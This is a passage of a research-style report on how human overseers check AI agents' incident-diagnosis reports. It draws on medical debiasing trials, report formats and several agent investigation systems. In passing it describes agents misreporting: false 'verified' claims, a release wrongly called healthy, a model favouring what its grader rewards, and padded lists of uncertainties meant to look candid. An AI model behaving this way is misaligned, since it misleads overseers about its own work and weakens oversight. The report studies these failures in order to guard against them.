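| Item | What the overseer does | Support from medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Compare when the first symptom appeared with when the supposed cause happened | Some, for concrete checks of this type |
| Error types searched | Find out which errors the agent searched for, then count errors of every type | Some, for the same reason |
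| Remaining symptoms | After the repair, see which measurements are still abnormal | Some, from the X-ray checklist |
| Known causes | Check the usual causes of this kind of failure | Good if the cause is on the list, otherwise none |
| Evidence that doesn't fit | Write down what the report's explanation fails to explain | Mixed, from deliberate reflection |
| Tests actually run | Open the output behind each "verified" or "ruled out" | None directly, but plausible |

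The first two items resemble the ECG checklist because each specifies what the overseer should check and where. In the release that Claude called healthy, counting all errors would have revealed the 77,000 that Claude's search had missed. Comparing timestamps would have shown that one alert fired before the change went live. A new team member could do both checks without knowing what such an incident usually looks like, which is an advantage over relying on an experienced colleague's doubts.

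Checking which tests the agent ran is closer to using a surgical checklist than a diagnostic one, because the test output either exists or doesn't. The check is therefore likely to catch false claims such as the "verified end-to-end" revenue report. The overseer still has to judge whether a test that ran could have exposed the problem, which takes knowledge the checklist doesn't provide.

Looking for evidence that doesn't fit is the checklist item most directly aimed at premature closure. Results for deliberate reflection are mixed, but the item is probably worth including if the overseer has to write down a specific observation, because a box labeled "I have considered contrary evidence" would be much easier to tick without thinking.

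The medical evidence gives little reason to add "what else could this be?" or a question about bias to a checklist. Such questions are easy to add, but each extra item makes people more likely to rush through the rest.

The overseer should fill in the checklist from the logs and monitoring tools, as with a table of alternatives, because an agent that missed an error type will also have left it out of its report.

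Three of these items (timestamps, error types and tests run) come from mistakes that Anthropic has already published, so they were bound to catch those mistakes. To find out whether they catch others, a team can try the checklist on its next 50 reports before anyone knows the true causes. Once the causes are known, the team can count how many wrong and correct reports each item flagged. An item that flags both at the same rate should come off the list. Only about five of the 50 reports may be wrong, so the team will be able to spot a useless item long before it can prove that a good one works.

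## Why debiasing results are weak and whether they apply to overseeing agents

Debiasing is any training, prompt or procedure meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment. It includes time-outs, checklists, requirements to consider alternatives, and courses about bias. Reviewers who have combined the trials generally find a small benefit.

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) pooled 29 experiments that tested these tools with 2,732 doctors and students. The results varied widely, but less so without three studies that had let people train with the tool beforehand. In the other 26, the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.29. If doctors average 60% on a set of cases and their scores typically differ from that average by 15 points (one standard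 deviation), a gain of 0.20 takes the average to 63%.

An effect this small helps explain why individual trials disagree. A trial comparing two groups needs about 390 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 37 in each, as in the SLOW trial, the chance is about one in seven. We should therefore expect many failures and a few successes if most of these tools work slightly, and a similar pattern if a few work well and the rest do nothing. Staal and colleagues found no factor that reliably predicted a larger gain.

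In an issue brief that doesn't pool the results, AHRQ considers content checklists more promising than process checklists but warns that few studies have tested either. In one of those studies, Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students easy and difficult cases. On difficult cases, a list of possible diseases improved the students' accuracy, but a general debiasing checklist didn't. On easy cases, students did worse with a checklist than without one. This is a concern for overseers if most of the reports they read are about easy incidents.

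Other reviews find somewhat larger effects. Prakash and two colleagues reviewed 44 studies but could pool only those on guided reflection, where the gain was 0.38 standard deviations. Outside medicine, Tangen, Saeri and colleagues combined randomized trials of debiasing training in education and found an effect of 0.26. But that figure measures the effect on how often people committed a bias, and someone can avoid a bias and still get the answer wrong.

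Nearly all this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) found mostly small studies at single hospitals, usually with students or residents. Researchers also describe biases far more often than they test remedies. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports that only five of 77 studies of bias in nursing tested a remedy.

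The results with real patients look better, but they mostly come from a different kind of remedy. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 26 studies. Six of the nine randomized studies found that the intervention worked. Many of the interventions added an alert or another reviewer and didn't try to change how the first doctor thought. In one program, emergency doctors read X-rays immediately, a radiologist read them again within 12 hours, and staff discussed common errors every month. Error rates fell, though the study wasn't randomized. The program had an advantage over a time-out because the second reading happened whether or not the first doctor felt any doubt.

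### Whether faulty reasoning or missing knowledge causes the errors

Debiasing may also have weak effects because it targets the wrong cause. Researchers have argued about this for years.

Croskerry, Mamede and another colleague (2013) treat debiasing as a skill that doctors need to reason well. In their view, fast intuitive thinking supplies a first answer, and slower analytical thinking should catch its mistakes but often doesn't. Doctors can therefore learn to recognize risky situations and apply a cognitive forcing strategy, a rule that makes them think again, such as looking for a second fracture after finding the first.

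Graber and colleagues' study of 100 errors supports this view, since lack of knowledge was rarely to blame. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, still teaches new emergency doctors that errors come mostly from faulty thinking, and considers the evidence on bias training mixed but leaning toward a benefit. Hartigan and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors and debiasing made fewer mistakes on written cases. However, the trial tested only the diagnosis of bipolar disorder in children, so it doesn't show that people can apply the training to other conditions.

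Norman and Monteiro are among those who think missing knowledge causes most errors. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024), which Norman co-wrote, attributes errors to a lack of knowledge rather than to faulty thinking processes. Knowledge here means mainly the experience of many cases, which lets a doctor recognize the next one. The paper advises teachers not to teach general debiasing strategies at all. Monteiro, in *How do doctors / nurses / paramedics / physician assistants etc. think?*, adds that many of the psychology experiments on bias deliberately recruited people who knew nothing about the subject, so their results are a poor guide to how doctors think.

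If intuition were the main source of error, more time to think should help. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors saw heart tracings and chest X-rays for between 0.175 seconds and one second. The doctors correctly classified about 70% to 83% of them as normal or abnormal, and did only slightly better with the longer times. In a second experiment, doctors had up to 20 seconds to make a diagnosis. Beyond five seconds, extra time produced more correct detections but also more false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed. These results concern images that a doctor can take in at a glance, and an engineer who has to read logs needs longer.

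Almost any error can be explained afterwards as either bias or a lack of knowledge. Researchers have named more than 100 biases, and the physicians in Zwaan's experiment couldn't agree on which ones were present in a case. If knowledge includes being able to recall the right disease at the right moment, then a doctor who knew about a disease but didn't think of it also lacked knowledge.

Suppose an engineer knows that caches can break but doesn't consider a broken cache when the graph shows requests rising. One side would call this premature closure, and the other would say the engineer hasn't seen enough broken caches. The disagreement matters mainly because it leads to different remedies. The engineer could learn about premature closure or practice telling a broken cache from a surge in demand. Medical researchers have tested both kinds of training.

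### Training people to look for a second diagnosis

*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reported a trial with final-year medical students in Canada. During an emergency medicine rotation, 145 students took a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias, the tendency to favor a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. They learned to monitor their own thinking for possible biases and counter them, and practiced on cases with X-rays or heart tracings. Another 46 students had that time for private study instead.

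More than three weeks later, all the students took an exam with 48 questions, six of which tested the training.

| Result | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Of those who looked, found the right one | 54% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there wasn't one | 64% | 77% |
| Found an uncommon diagnosis that resembled a common one | 45% | 45% |

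None of these differences was statistically significant. In both groups, students were more likely to name a nonexistent second diagnosis than to look for a real one. This comparison is rough because the images were different, but it suggests that the students didn't know what a second problem would look like. Telling a new engineer to look for a second cause could likewise lead them to report many that don't exist.

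The trial has weaknesses. It could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Pelaccia and colleagues describe it as randomized, but the first eight groups of students to take the rotation got the seminar and the next three didn't. Students may also have forgotten a single class after three weeks. But forgetting probably doesn't fully explain the result, because in an earlier pilot by Sherbino, Yip and colleagues, most of the 56 students took the test immediately and still applied the training poorly.

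Sherbino and colleagues suggest that the students may already have been thinking analytically, which would leave the training little to correct. Experts rely more on intuition, so they might benefit more. Nobody has shown that they do, but if they do, debiasing courses would suit experienced engineers better than the newcomers who seem to need them most.

### Training people to tell similar diseases apart

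Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, took the other approach by training residents to tell specific diseases apart, without general lessons about bias. The 91 residents, at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals, each spent two hours on written cases of diseases that cause either chronic diarrhea or jaundice, a yellowing of the skin. For each case, they compared several possible diseases, listed the findings that set them apart, and checked their lists against tables that experts had filled in.

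A week later, the researchers tried to mislead the residents by first having them judge a case of inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhea, or of hepatitis, which causes jaundice. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three looked like bowel disease and three looked like hepatitis, but all six were actually other diseases. Each resident had trained on half of these diseases.

| Average score per case (0 to 1) | Trained on these diseases | Not trained on them |
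|---|---|---|
| After a misleading case that looked similar | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without one | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The misleading case lowered scores by 0.12 on diseases the residents hadn't trained on and by only 0.01 on those they had. Mamede and colleagues conclude that knowing the distinguishing features protects doctors from availability bias. The training may also have simply made the residents better at diagnosing these diseases. Trained residents scored higher in both rows, although the gap in the second row could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show that training helped more after a misleading case.

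Either kind of improvement would help an overseer. The result also suggests that both sides of the dispute are partly right, since a misleading case did cause errors and specific knowledge reduced them. But even the trained residents scored only 0.40, and Mamede and colleagues expect the benefit to be limited to the diseases they taught. A team would have to repeat the exercise for each type of failure.

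Comparing this experiment directly with Sherbino's would be unfair because Mamede's participants were qualified doctors, their training included detailed feedback, and they took the test two weeks sooner. A company could run a fairer comparison with its own engineers. Half would attend a session on premature closure, while the other half spent the same time learning to tell a surge in demand from a broken cache. Everyone would then judge old agent reports, some of them wrong, about cache failures and other kinds of failure. If Norman's side is right, the second group should do better than the first on the cache reports and no better on the rest.

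How the examples are arranged may also matter. Pelaccia and colleagues recommend mixing different kinds of cases so that learners have to tell them apart. In one experiment, students who learned to read heart tracings this way were about 50% more accurate on a new test. A team with a good archive of past incidents could do the same with little preparation by shuffling the incidents.

### The case for applying medical results to overseers

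It is tempting to assume that whatever helps doctors will help overseers too. That assumption depends on three premises:

1. Overseers stop early for the same reasons as doctors.
2. The remedies act on those reasons.
3. The different setting doesn't change how well the remedies work.

All three are open to serious objections, although the case for some remedies doesn't need all of them.

### Whether overseers stop early for the same reasons

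There is reasonable evidence that someone else's conclusion can narrow a person's thinking much as their own first impression does. The medical experiments with wrong AI advice suggest this. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* also suggests it. In this small study, the framing of a case affected whether clinicians identified a particular diagnosis and whether they thought of it first. The researchers want to test this next at handovers, when one clinician passes a patient to another. An agent report is more like a handover than a doctor's own first impression.

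The best objection is that the overseer did not do the search. A doctor who settles on the wrong disease has usually examined the patient. Kämmer and colleagues explain that the diagnoses a doctor considers determine what information the doctor collects, and that family doctors who think of several possibilities early ask more questions. The facts an overseer receives therefore depend on which explanation the agent was pursuing. If Claude queried only the traffic, an overseer can reconsider the report for an hour without learning that the cache is empty.

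Overseers may also accept a report because they trust the agent or because checking would take too long, and neither is quite the same as being attached to one's own idea. These different causes could need different remedies. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that even anchoring and confirmation bias, which are closely related, need different remedies. It recommends delays and alternative hypotheses for anchoring, and a deliberate search for contrary evidence for confirmation bias. The trials don't support matching remedies to biases so neatly, but excessive trust in an agent probably doesn't respond to exactly the same remedy as excessive trust in oneself.

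The premise is therefore partly true. Doctors and overseers can both fail to consider a second explanation, but an overseer is more likely to lack the facts that would suggest one.

### Whether the remedies act on those reasons

This premise looks weak for courses and warnings about bias. According to Hartigan and colleagues, Croskerry's approach requires a doctor to know about the bias, notice it in their own thinking, decide to do something about it, and apply the right strategy. If doctors manage each step 70% of the time, and success at one doesn't affect the others, they complete all four only 24% of the time. Even then, they need enough knowledge to find the right answer.

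Noticing the risk of bias may be the hardest step in debiasing. In one program that Hartigan and colleagues describe, trained teachers helped family medicine residents apply debiasing techniques to real patients during clinic visits, but the residents became no better at recognizing when they were at risk of bias. An overseer reading a fluent, plausible report probably has even fewer signs of that risk to notice.

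Mamede's experiment gives better support for teaching people specific distinctions. The training was meant to help residents tell similar diseases apart, and their scores suggest that it did. The benefit of deliberate reflection is harder to interpret because it might come from the procedure itself or simply from looking at the evidence again.

However, a remedy can catch an error without acting on its cause. A radiologist who rereads an X-ray can find a missed fracture whether the emergency doctor was biased, ignorant or tired. Counting errors of every type can likewise expose a false all-clear, whether the overseer would have trusted it out of habit or for lack of time. This is a good reason to prefer checks on the system to exercises in self-awareness.

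### Whether the setting changes the effect

Debiasing seems to have small benefits outside medicine too. Tangen and colleagues found an average effect in general education close to the one Staal and colleagues found in medicine, which is some evidence that the results apply in new settings. But neither average covers people judging an agent's work, which differs from medicine in ways that could make debiasing work better or worse.

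The overseer may know less than the agent, which is a major disadvantage. An engineer reviewing a diagnosis of unfamiliar code may be like the students who did worse on complex cases when they reflected. Asking the engineer to reconsider won't supply the missing knowledge, but the agent could help by explaining which result would distinguish its diagnosis from another.

The number of reports is another problem. An overseer who reads 40 reports a day would need two hours to take a three-minute time-out for each, or five hours and 20 minutes to reflect on each for eight minutes. Participants in a medical experiment typically work through a few cases, know that someone is studying them, and get many of the cases wrong. An overseer may read dozens of correct reports before meeting a wrong one, and by then may be approving reports without reading them carefully.

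The overseer is better off in other ways. The residents who used a checklist to review a heart diagnosis benefited only when they could examine the simulator again. Engineers can nearly always collect more evidence while the system is running and its logs still exist.

The agent's work also leaves a record. A doctor can't reliably list every possibility they considered and dropped, but an overseer can open the log and see which queries the agent ran. In the cache outage, if the log showed five queries about traffic and none about the cache, the overseer could see what the agent hadn't checked without guessing what it was thinking. A long log takes time to read, so this advantage depends on being able to search it.

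An overseer can also rerun the agent without showing it the first conclusion, whereas a doctor can't forget a first impression. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and a second run disagrees with 20 of the wrong ones and 45 of the correct ones. When the two runs disagree, the chance that the report is wrong rises from 10% to 31%, which is worth knowing if a rerun costs a few cents. But when they agree, the chance falls only to 8.6%, because the agent tends to repeat its mistakes, as when Palcuie got the same wrong answer about capacity every time.

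A different agent told to look for rival causes could do better than a plain rerun. It would give the overseer specific possibilities to check, like a content checklist written for that incident, and it could run some of the tests itself. It might also miss the same things as the first agent, especially if both use the same model. Sherbino's students show that anyone told to find a second cause may name one that isn't there, so the overseer should have each rival cause tested before acting on it.

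Training can shape an agent's report to win approval, and medicine may have studied this difference least. A doctor's first impression can be wrong, but nobody has optimized it to persuade the doctor. Developers train models on graders' scores, and a late version of o3 tended to favor what it predicted its grader would reward. If graders reward reports that sound complete, training could remove the gaps and hesitations that would otherwise prompt an overseer to investigate further.

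A colleague who badly wants a patient admitted may also present the case selectively, but the doctor usually knows about that motive and can allow for it. The medical trials mostly used difficult or misleading cases, not explanations that had been through many rounds of selection for approval, so they may overstate how well an overseer can find flaws in a report by reading it critically. Checking the logs is less vulnerable to this problem, provided the agent can't edit them, because more persuasive wording doesn't change which queries the agent ran.

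## Agent reports and review procedures designed to keep an investigation open

Teams can also rely less on the overseer's self-discipline by changing what reaches the overseer. Some designs change what the agent report contains. Others have the overseer form a view before reading the report, or withhold the first theory from some of the agents searching for the cause. Researchers have mostly tested these designs by scoring the agents' output and have rarely measured what people do with it.

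### Ranked lists and step-by-step reasoning

A list of possible causes ranked by likelihood, which a report could include to keep alternatives in view, helped people little in the best test of this approach.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. The control group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

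- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis

The researchers left the model's mistakes in. The radiologists typed their own diagnosis and could take as long as they liked.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but both gains could be due to chance. The step-by-step group beat the list group by 9.7 points, with a margin of error that runs from 3.2 to 16.3 points.

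The formats differed most when the model was wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis as their own, or the first diagnosis when the model gave a list. The ranges cover cases with sound and unsound explanations.

| Format | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

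The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step accounts 189, so length doesn't explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors choose from it and stop thinking about what it leaves out. A chain of reasoning gives them steps they can check against what they know. The Berlin experiment on checklists fits this explanation, since having a list made students more confident even when it didn't contain the answer.

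The evidence on wrong advice is thin, though. Out of 20 cases, the model was wrong in five with the single diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning, and the first item on its list was wrong in seven. These weren't all the same cases, so some errors may have been harder to spot than others. The step-by-step group also got better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the list group scored 95.8%, the step-by-step group 94.0% and the control group 77.6%. The model was probably right in nearly all of those cases, given how high the first two scores are, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people handle its mistakes. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right still favored step-by-step reasoning.

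The experiment also couldn't measure whether the radiologists would keep investigating, because they had no further tests to order. But the experiment is still a good reason to avoid a bare ranked list in an agent report. In the cache outage, such a list might name a demand surge, a bad release and a network fault, and an overseer could weigh all three carefully without ever considering the cache.

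### Reasons for dismissing a cause

An agent can also explain in its report why it rejected each alternative. Elastic, a company that sells software for searching logs, built a demonstration of this with four small services. The exchange-rate service began refusing about a third of its requests because its saved rates were too old, which made the pricing and checkout services fail too. In the same minute, a new version of the checkout service went live and an unrelated product-search service started timing out.

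Elastic's standard agent found the exchange-rate fault but also tried to connect it to the new version. In three runs, it invented three different explanations for the connection. Elastic then gave another agent three purpose-built queries and told it to name at least three candidate causes before testing any. For each candidate, the agent had to state an observation that would disprove it. The agent could dismiss a candidate only after finding that observation, not just because another seemed more likely. This agent finished in 72 seconds.

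| Candidate | The agent's reason for dismissing it | What an overseer could check |
|---|---|---|
| New checkout version | The old and new versions failed about equally often (28.2% and 27.2%) | Whether both versions were serving customers at the same time |
| Product-search fault | No request had errors from both product search and checkout | Whether the logs follow each request across all the services |
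| Database failure | No database errors in the checkout logs | How many log entries the agent read |

The first dismissal is strong, since a faulty new version should have failed more often than the old one. The third is weak because its query returns only the five most recent errors from one service, although 2,043 checkouts had failed. If a database fault had caused a tenth of those failures, spread evenly, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five entries showed it. The two dismissals look equally final in the report. The main benefit of naming the query is that an overseer who opened it would see the problem within seconds.

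Elastic wrote the queries for this one incident and didn't test the report on readers. It found that an agent with the same queries and only one line of instructions still ruled out the release and the product-search fault every time, so good queries may matter more than long instructions about how to reason.

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running score for each possible cause. The system breaks a cause into claims that the data could support or contradict, and sends specialist agents to check them. Each check returns "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient". The cause's score is the number of supporting results minus the number of contradicting ones.

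This record shows the overseer which causes the agents considered, but the score is biased toward whatever they investigated most. In the cache outage, three supporting results about traffic would give the surge a score of three, while a broken cache that nobody had checked would stay at zero. As a safeguard, JustDiag shouldn't mark a case as resolved until it has evidence that separates the leading cause from its rivals. Even so, an overseer should look at how many checks the agents ran on each rival before trusting the ranking.

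Bi and colleagues tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a large data center. An AI judge scored its answers against accounts written by engineers. JustDiag averaged 57.7 points, and the same system without the record of claims and rival causes averaged 51.0. JustDiag also scored higher for the quality of its investigation record, but part of that score comes from producing the items it was built to produce. In a test on ten incidents, removing the competition between causes raised the score for the final answer from 53.6 to 55.8. That difference may be noise, but it is also possible that rival causes help the reader more than they help the agent. This is a guess, because no readers took part.

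### Links to queries, including the ones that failed

*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent system that Meta uses to investigate failures in its infrastructure. Diviner marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the observations on which that label is based. Each observation includes the period and system the query covered.

Diviner also separates a query that found nothing from a query that failed. A timeout or a refused permission can't count as evidence, and an empty result counts only for what the query searched. Under this rule, Claude could have reported only that it had found no errors of the type it searched for, not that the release was healthy. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pick the wrong query or misread a valid result, but the link at least lets someone else find the mistake.

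Across the incidents that Meta scored, Diviner named the exact cause 45% of the time and gave a useful direction 60% of the time. When Meta ran the same Claude model with and without Diviner, the system raised the score for naming the exact cause by 11 percentage points (uncertainty range 3 to 20). But the match between the model's claims and its evidence didn't clearly improve. The gain may have come mostly from the diagnostic knowledge Meta's engineers had added, though the comparison can't isolate that knowledge's effect.

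In teams that had added knowledge about their own services to Diviner, incidents that involved it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation. In teams that had not, the reduction was between zero and 10%. The comparison was not randomized, so other differences could explain some of these results. Shorter incidents also don't show that engineers investigated well, because a team that stops too early finishes sooner too.

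### Listing what the data could not settle

In Elastic's demonstration, the exchange rates were already 1,127 seconds old when the first request failed, past the 900-second limit. Something had stopped updating them earlier, but no log recorded when. The agent's report listed this as a gap, and Elastic names the job that fetches the rates as the next place to look. Without that entry, an overseer might have refreshed the rates by hand and closed the ticket while the job was still broken.

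In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) offer a criterion for what belongs on such a list. They studied a stock-trading system built with the help of AI agents. Its records didn't fully show which version of the software had produced each recommendation. They argue that records settle a claim only if the answer is the same in every history that fits them. The graph in the cache outage fits both a surge in demand and a broken cache, so "demand rose" belongs among the open questions until someone counts the prompts users sent. Liu and Chen didn't test whether the criterion improves diagnosis, but an overseer can apply it in a minute by looking for another explanation that fits all the evidence in the report.

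JustDiag can mark a case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. In one incident with a surge in connections and struggling disks, the version without the record of rival explanations identified the disks as the cause and marked the case resolved. JustDiag marked it stalled. It listed an overloaded application as the leading explanation, kept two rival explanations open, and named a check that could distinguish among them, so an overseer reading the report would know what to do next. But JustDiag marked 61 of the 66 cases as resolved, and its average score was 57.7, so some of those diagnoses were probably wrong or incomplete.

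An agent could also fill a list of gaps with trivial uncertainties and look candid, much as Mythos 5 flagged minor decisions as judgment calls. A team could guard against this by requiring the agent to name, for each gap, a check that would close it and what the team would do differently depending on the result.

### Whether better agents still need the structure

Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, think much of what these procedures add is becoming a burden. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, they write that earlier agents were too quick to declare an answer and didn't explore broadly enough, so companies compensated with long prompts and custom structures. They write that as models improve, those additions can start to hinder them. Devin Oncall solved every problem in SREGym-Lite, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and fix faults in live systems.

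They are probably right about much of the prompting, and Elastic's one-line instruction is consistent with their view. Diviner's results suggest that local knowledge and good tools still help. Separately, an overseer needs the report's links and open questions to decide whether to check it. If agents improve until only one report in 100 is wrong, an hour-long check will rarely be worthwhile, but opening a link takes a minute and may still be.

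### Having the overseer go first

Before opening the agent's report, an overseer can also spend a few minutes looking at the alerts and main graphs, then write down the most likely cause and what they would check. The agent can work in the meantime, so this needn't delay anything. In the cache outage, an engineer who had written "check the cache" would notice that Claude's report didn't mention the cache.

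Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think before they accept a system's advice, significantly reduced over-reliance on AI. In the later experiment by Yu and colleagues on rare blood diseases, physicians also gave their own diagnosis first, but all of them did so, so the experiment can't show what difference the order made.

Forming a hypothesis before reading the agent's report may protect an overseer from a wrong report, but it may also make them slower to accept a right one. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which suggestions improved family doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. If most reports are right, the slower acceptance could do more harm than the protection does good. The overseer can reduce that risk by running a test that distinguishes between the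 two explanations when they disagree with the report.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, works out how much the order could matter in safety engineering, where people look for ways a machine might hurt someone. The "competence shadow" is the narrowing of a reviewer's thinking after reading an AI system's analysis. Siddique assumes that a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first, the reviewer keeps its findings and looks for the rest, but with four handicaps:

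- The AI's framing leaves only 80% of the possible hazards easy to think of.
- The reviewer spends 30% of their effort on exploring and the rest on checking the AI's findings.
- They keep only 70% of the hazards they find that the AI didn't.
- Managers cut the time to 60%, because the AI was so fast.

Multiplied together, these factors leave the reviewer with about 10% of their usual ability. The reviewer finds 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed, which brings the total found to 68%, well below the 85% they would have found alone. If the person goes first and the AI then looks for gaps, the total is 90%. Three people and an AI system working separately find 88%.

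Siddique chose the inputs for illustration and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven. The 88% assumes three people, and with only one the same formula gives 84%. More importantly, Siddique says that time cuts also affect a person who goes first, but leaves them out of that formula. Putting them in changes the result:

| Order | With full time | With 60% of the time |
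|---|---|---|
| AI first, then one reviewer | 70% | 68% |
| One person first, then AI | 90% | 67% |

On these assumptions, going first helps a great deal, but only if the person has time to think. Giving overseers 30 seconds to write something down before the report appears probably won't help much. The model is also about finding many hazards, whereas an outage may have only one or two causes.

### Keeping the first theory away from some agents

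Investigations often begin with a guess. When a colleague files a ticket that mentions a likely cause, every agent that reads it may start from that cause.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl et al., 2026) describes an AI system that investigates tickets about Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The system splits each ticket into the observed symptoms and the reporter's theory. Several agents then investigate in separate sessions, each using a different method and seeing only the symptoms. Another agent gets the theory and has to look for evidence both for and against it. Every agent must also report evidence against its own hypothesis or state that it found none. The system then merges the hypotheses and ranks one higher if several agents reached it independently.

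The researchers tested this on 12 past incidents against a single agent with the same model and tools. Two of the incidents show why one agent should get the theory, rather than all or none.

In the first, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The truck checked for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and briefly exceeding a reduced speed limit had turned that check off. The reporter had noticed the excess speed but blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory and missed the fault. In the new system, an agent that had never seen the theory found the fault.

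In the second incident, only the agent assigned to the reporter's theory produced a hypothesis that both of the study's human experts gave top marks. If the system had thrown the theory away, it would have lost the best explanation.

The split at the start has to be done carefully. The brief excess of speed was a fact, and without it the agent couldn't have found the terrain fault. The ranking also caused trouble in that incident, because the right answer came third when only one agent had found it. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks here, because they all start from the same extracted timeline and may miss whatever it leaves out.

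The system named the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of the 12 incidents, compared with 8 for the single agent. That difference could easily be due to chance. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent, but $8.69 is still very little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

Two engineers who knew how each fault had been fixed then rated the hypotheses. One accepted a top-three hypothesis in nine incidents and the other in four. If people who know the answer disagree this much, an overseer who doesn't know it will find it even harder to judge an explanation by reading it. The engineers agreed more about the timeline of events, which both found useful in eight incidents, including two where neither had accepted any of the hypotheses. An agent report could therefore put the timeline before the diagnosis, so the overseer has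 something to reason from even when the diagnosis is wrong. However, the engineers rated old cases, and nobody has tested the system on people in the middle of an investigation.

### What the engineer at Amazon could have detected

The Kiro team's agent at Amazon, which diagnosed the stalled responses in under 14 minutes, uses several of these ideas. Somarouthu reports that the agent links every claim it posts to the query that produced it. When a judgment call is ambiguous, the system submits it to models from three providers and treats disagreement as a sign that it needs more evidence.

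The agent had ruled out every hypothesis except a production bug and a capacity change, and its brief left the on-call engineer to choose between them. Each called for a different action, and Somarouthu gives the engineer's reply as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". To choose well, the engineer needed evidence that distinguished a bug from a capacity change.

An experienced engineer could have noticed from the brief alone that a familiar cause was missing, or that a supposed cause came after the first stalled response. They could also have opened the links and found a query that covered the wrong hour or too few log entries. But the links led only to queries the agent had run, so the engineer would have had to look at the system themselves to discover a cause the agent hadn't considered.

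Suppose opening the links would have taken ten minutes, the brief had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the links had a 60% chance of exposing the error. By the stopping rule, opening them would have been worthwhile if a wrong action would waste more than about two hours and 50 minutes. With customers affected, the engineer might reasonably act first and open the links afterwards.

The three models offer less protection than one might expect. The system consults them only when a call seems ambiguous, so an agent that is confidently wrong may never consult them. If all three judge the same collected evidence, they can all reach the wrong conclusion because nobody opened a relevant log. Later investigations may not be independent either, since the team feeds each stored correction into every future session. This would spread false lessons as effectively as true ones, and Somarouthu admits that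 the lesson-capture component once accepted whatever text was pending.

### An experiment on continued search

None of these studies shows whether a better report makes an engineer keep investigating. Siddique calls for controlled studies that measure how safety engineers divide their effort and what they discover independently. A similar study of overseers could replay incidents with known causes, so researchers could show people wrong reports without endangering a live system.

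Each engineer would work through 12 incidents in a day, with access to the saved logs and graphs. The researchers would randomly assign engineers to three groups. The first would get no agent report, providing a baseline that many of the trials of wrong AI advice lacked. The second would get an ordinary report with a conclusion and supporting evidence. The third would get the same conclusion with the reasons for dismissing each alternative explanation, links to the queries, and a list of what the data couldn't settle.

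Nine of the reports would be correct, two would be wrong, and one would name a real cause but miss another. The wrong ones should be mistakes an agent actually made on these incidents, because errors invented by researchers may be easier or harder to spot. Engineers would know that some reports are wrong but not how many. They would also have other tickets waiting, so that continuing to search would delay other work, as it does on the job.

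Before the experiment, the researchers would list the evidence that could expose each error, such as the cache statistics. They would mainly measure whether the engineer opened that evidence before closing the ticket. They would also count how many causes not mentioned in the report each engineer tested. Rerunning the agent's query wouldn't count, and whoever classifies the queries shouldn't know which report the engineer had seen.

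If the longer report lists the decisive check among its gaps, an engineer who runs that check is following the report rather than searching independently. That is still useful, but the researchers should analyze those incidents separately.

Suppose 40% of engineers open the decisive evidence after an ordinary report and 60% do so after the longer one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 97 wrong reports per group. If each engineer gets two wrong reports, each group needs at least 49 engineers, and probably 60 or more, because the same person's two results will tend to be alike.

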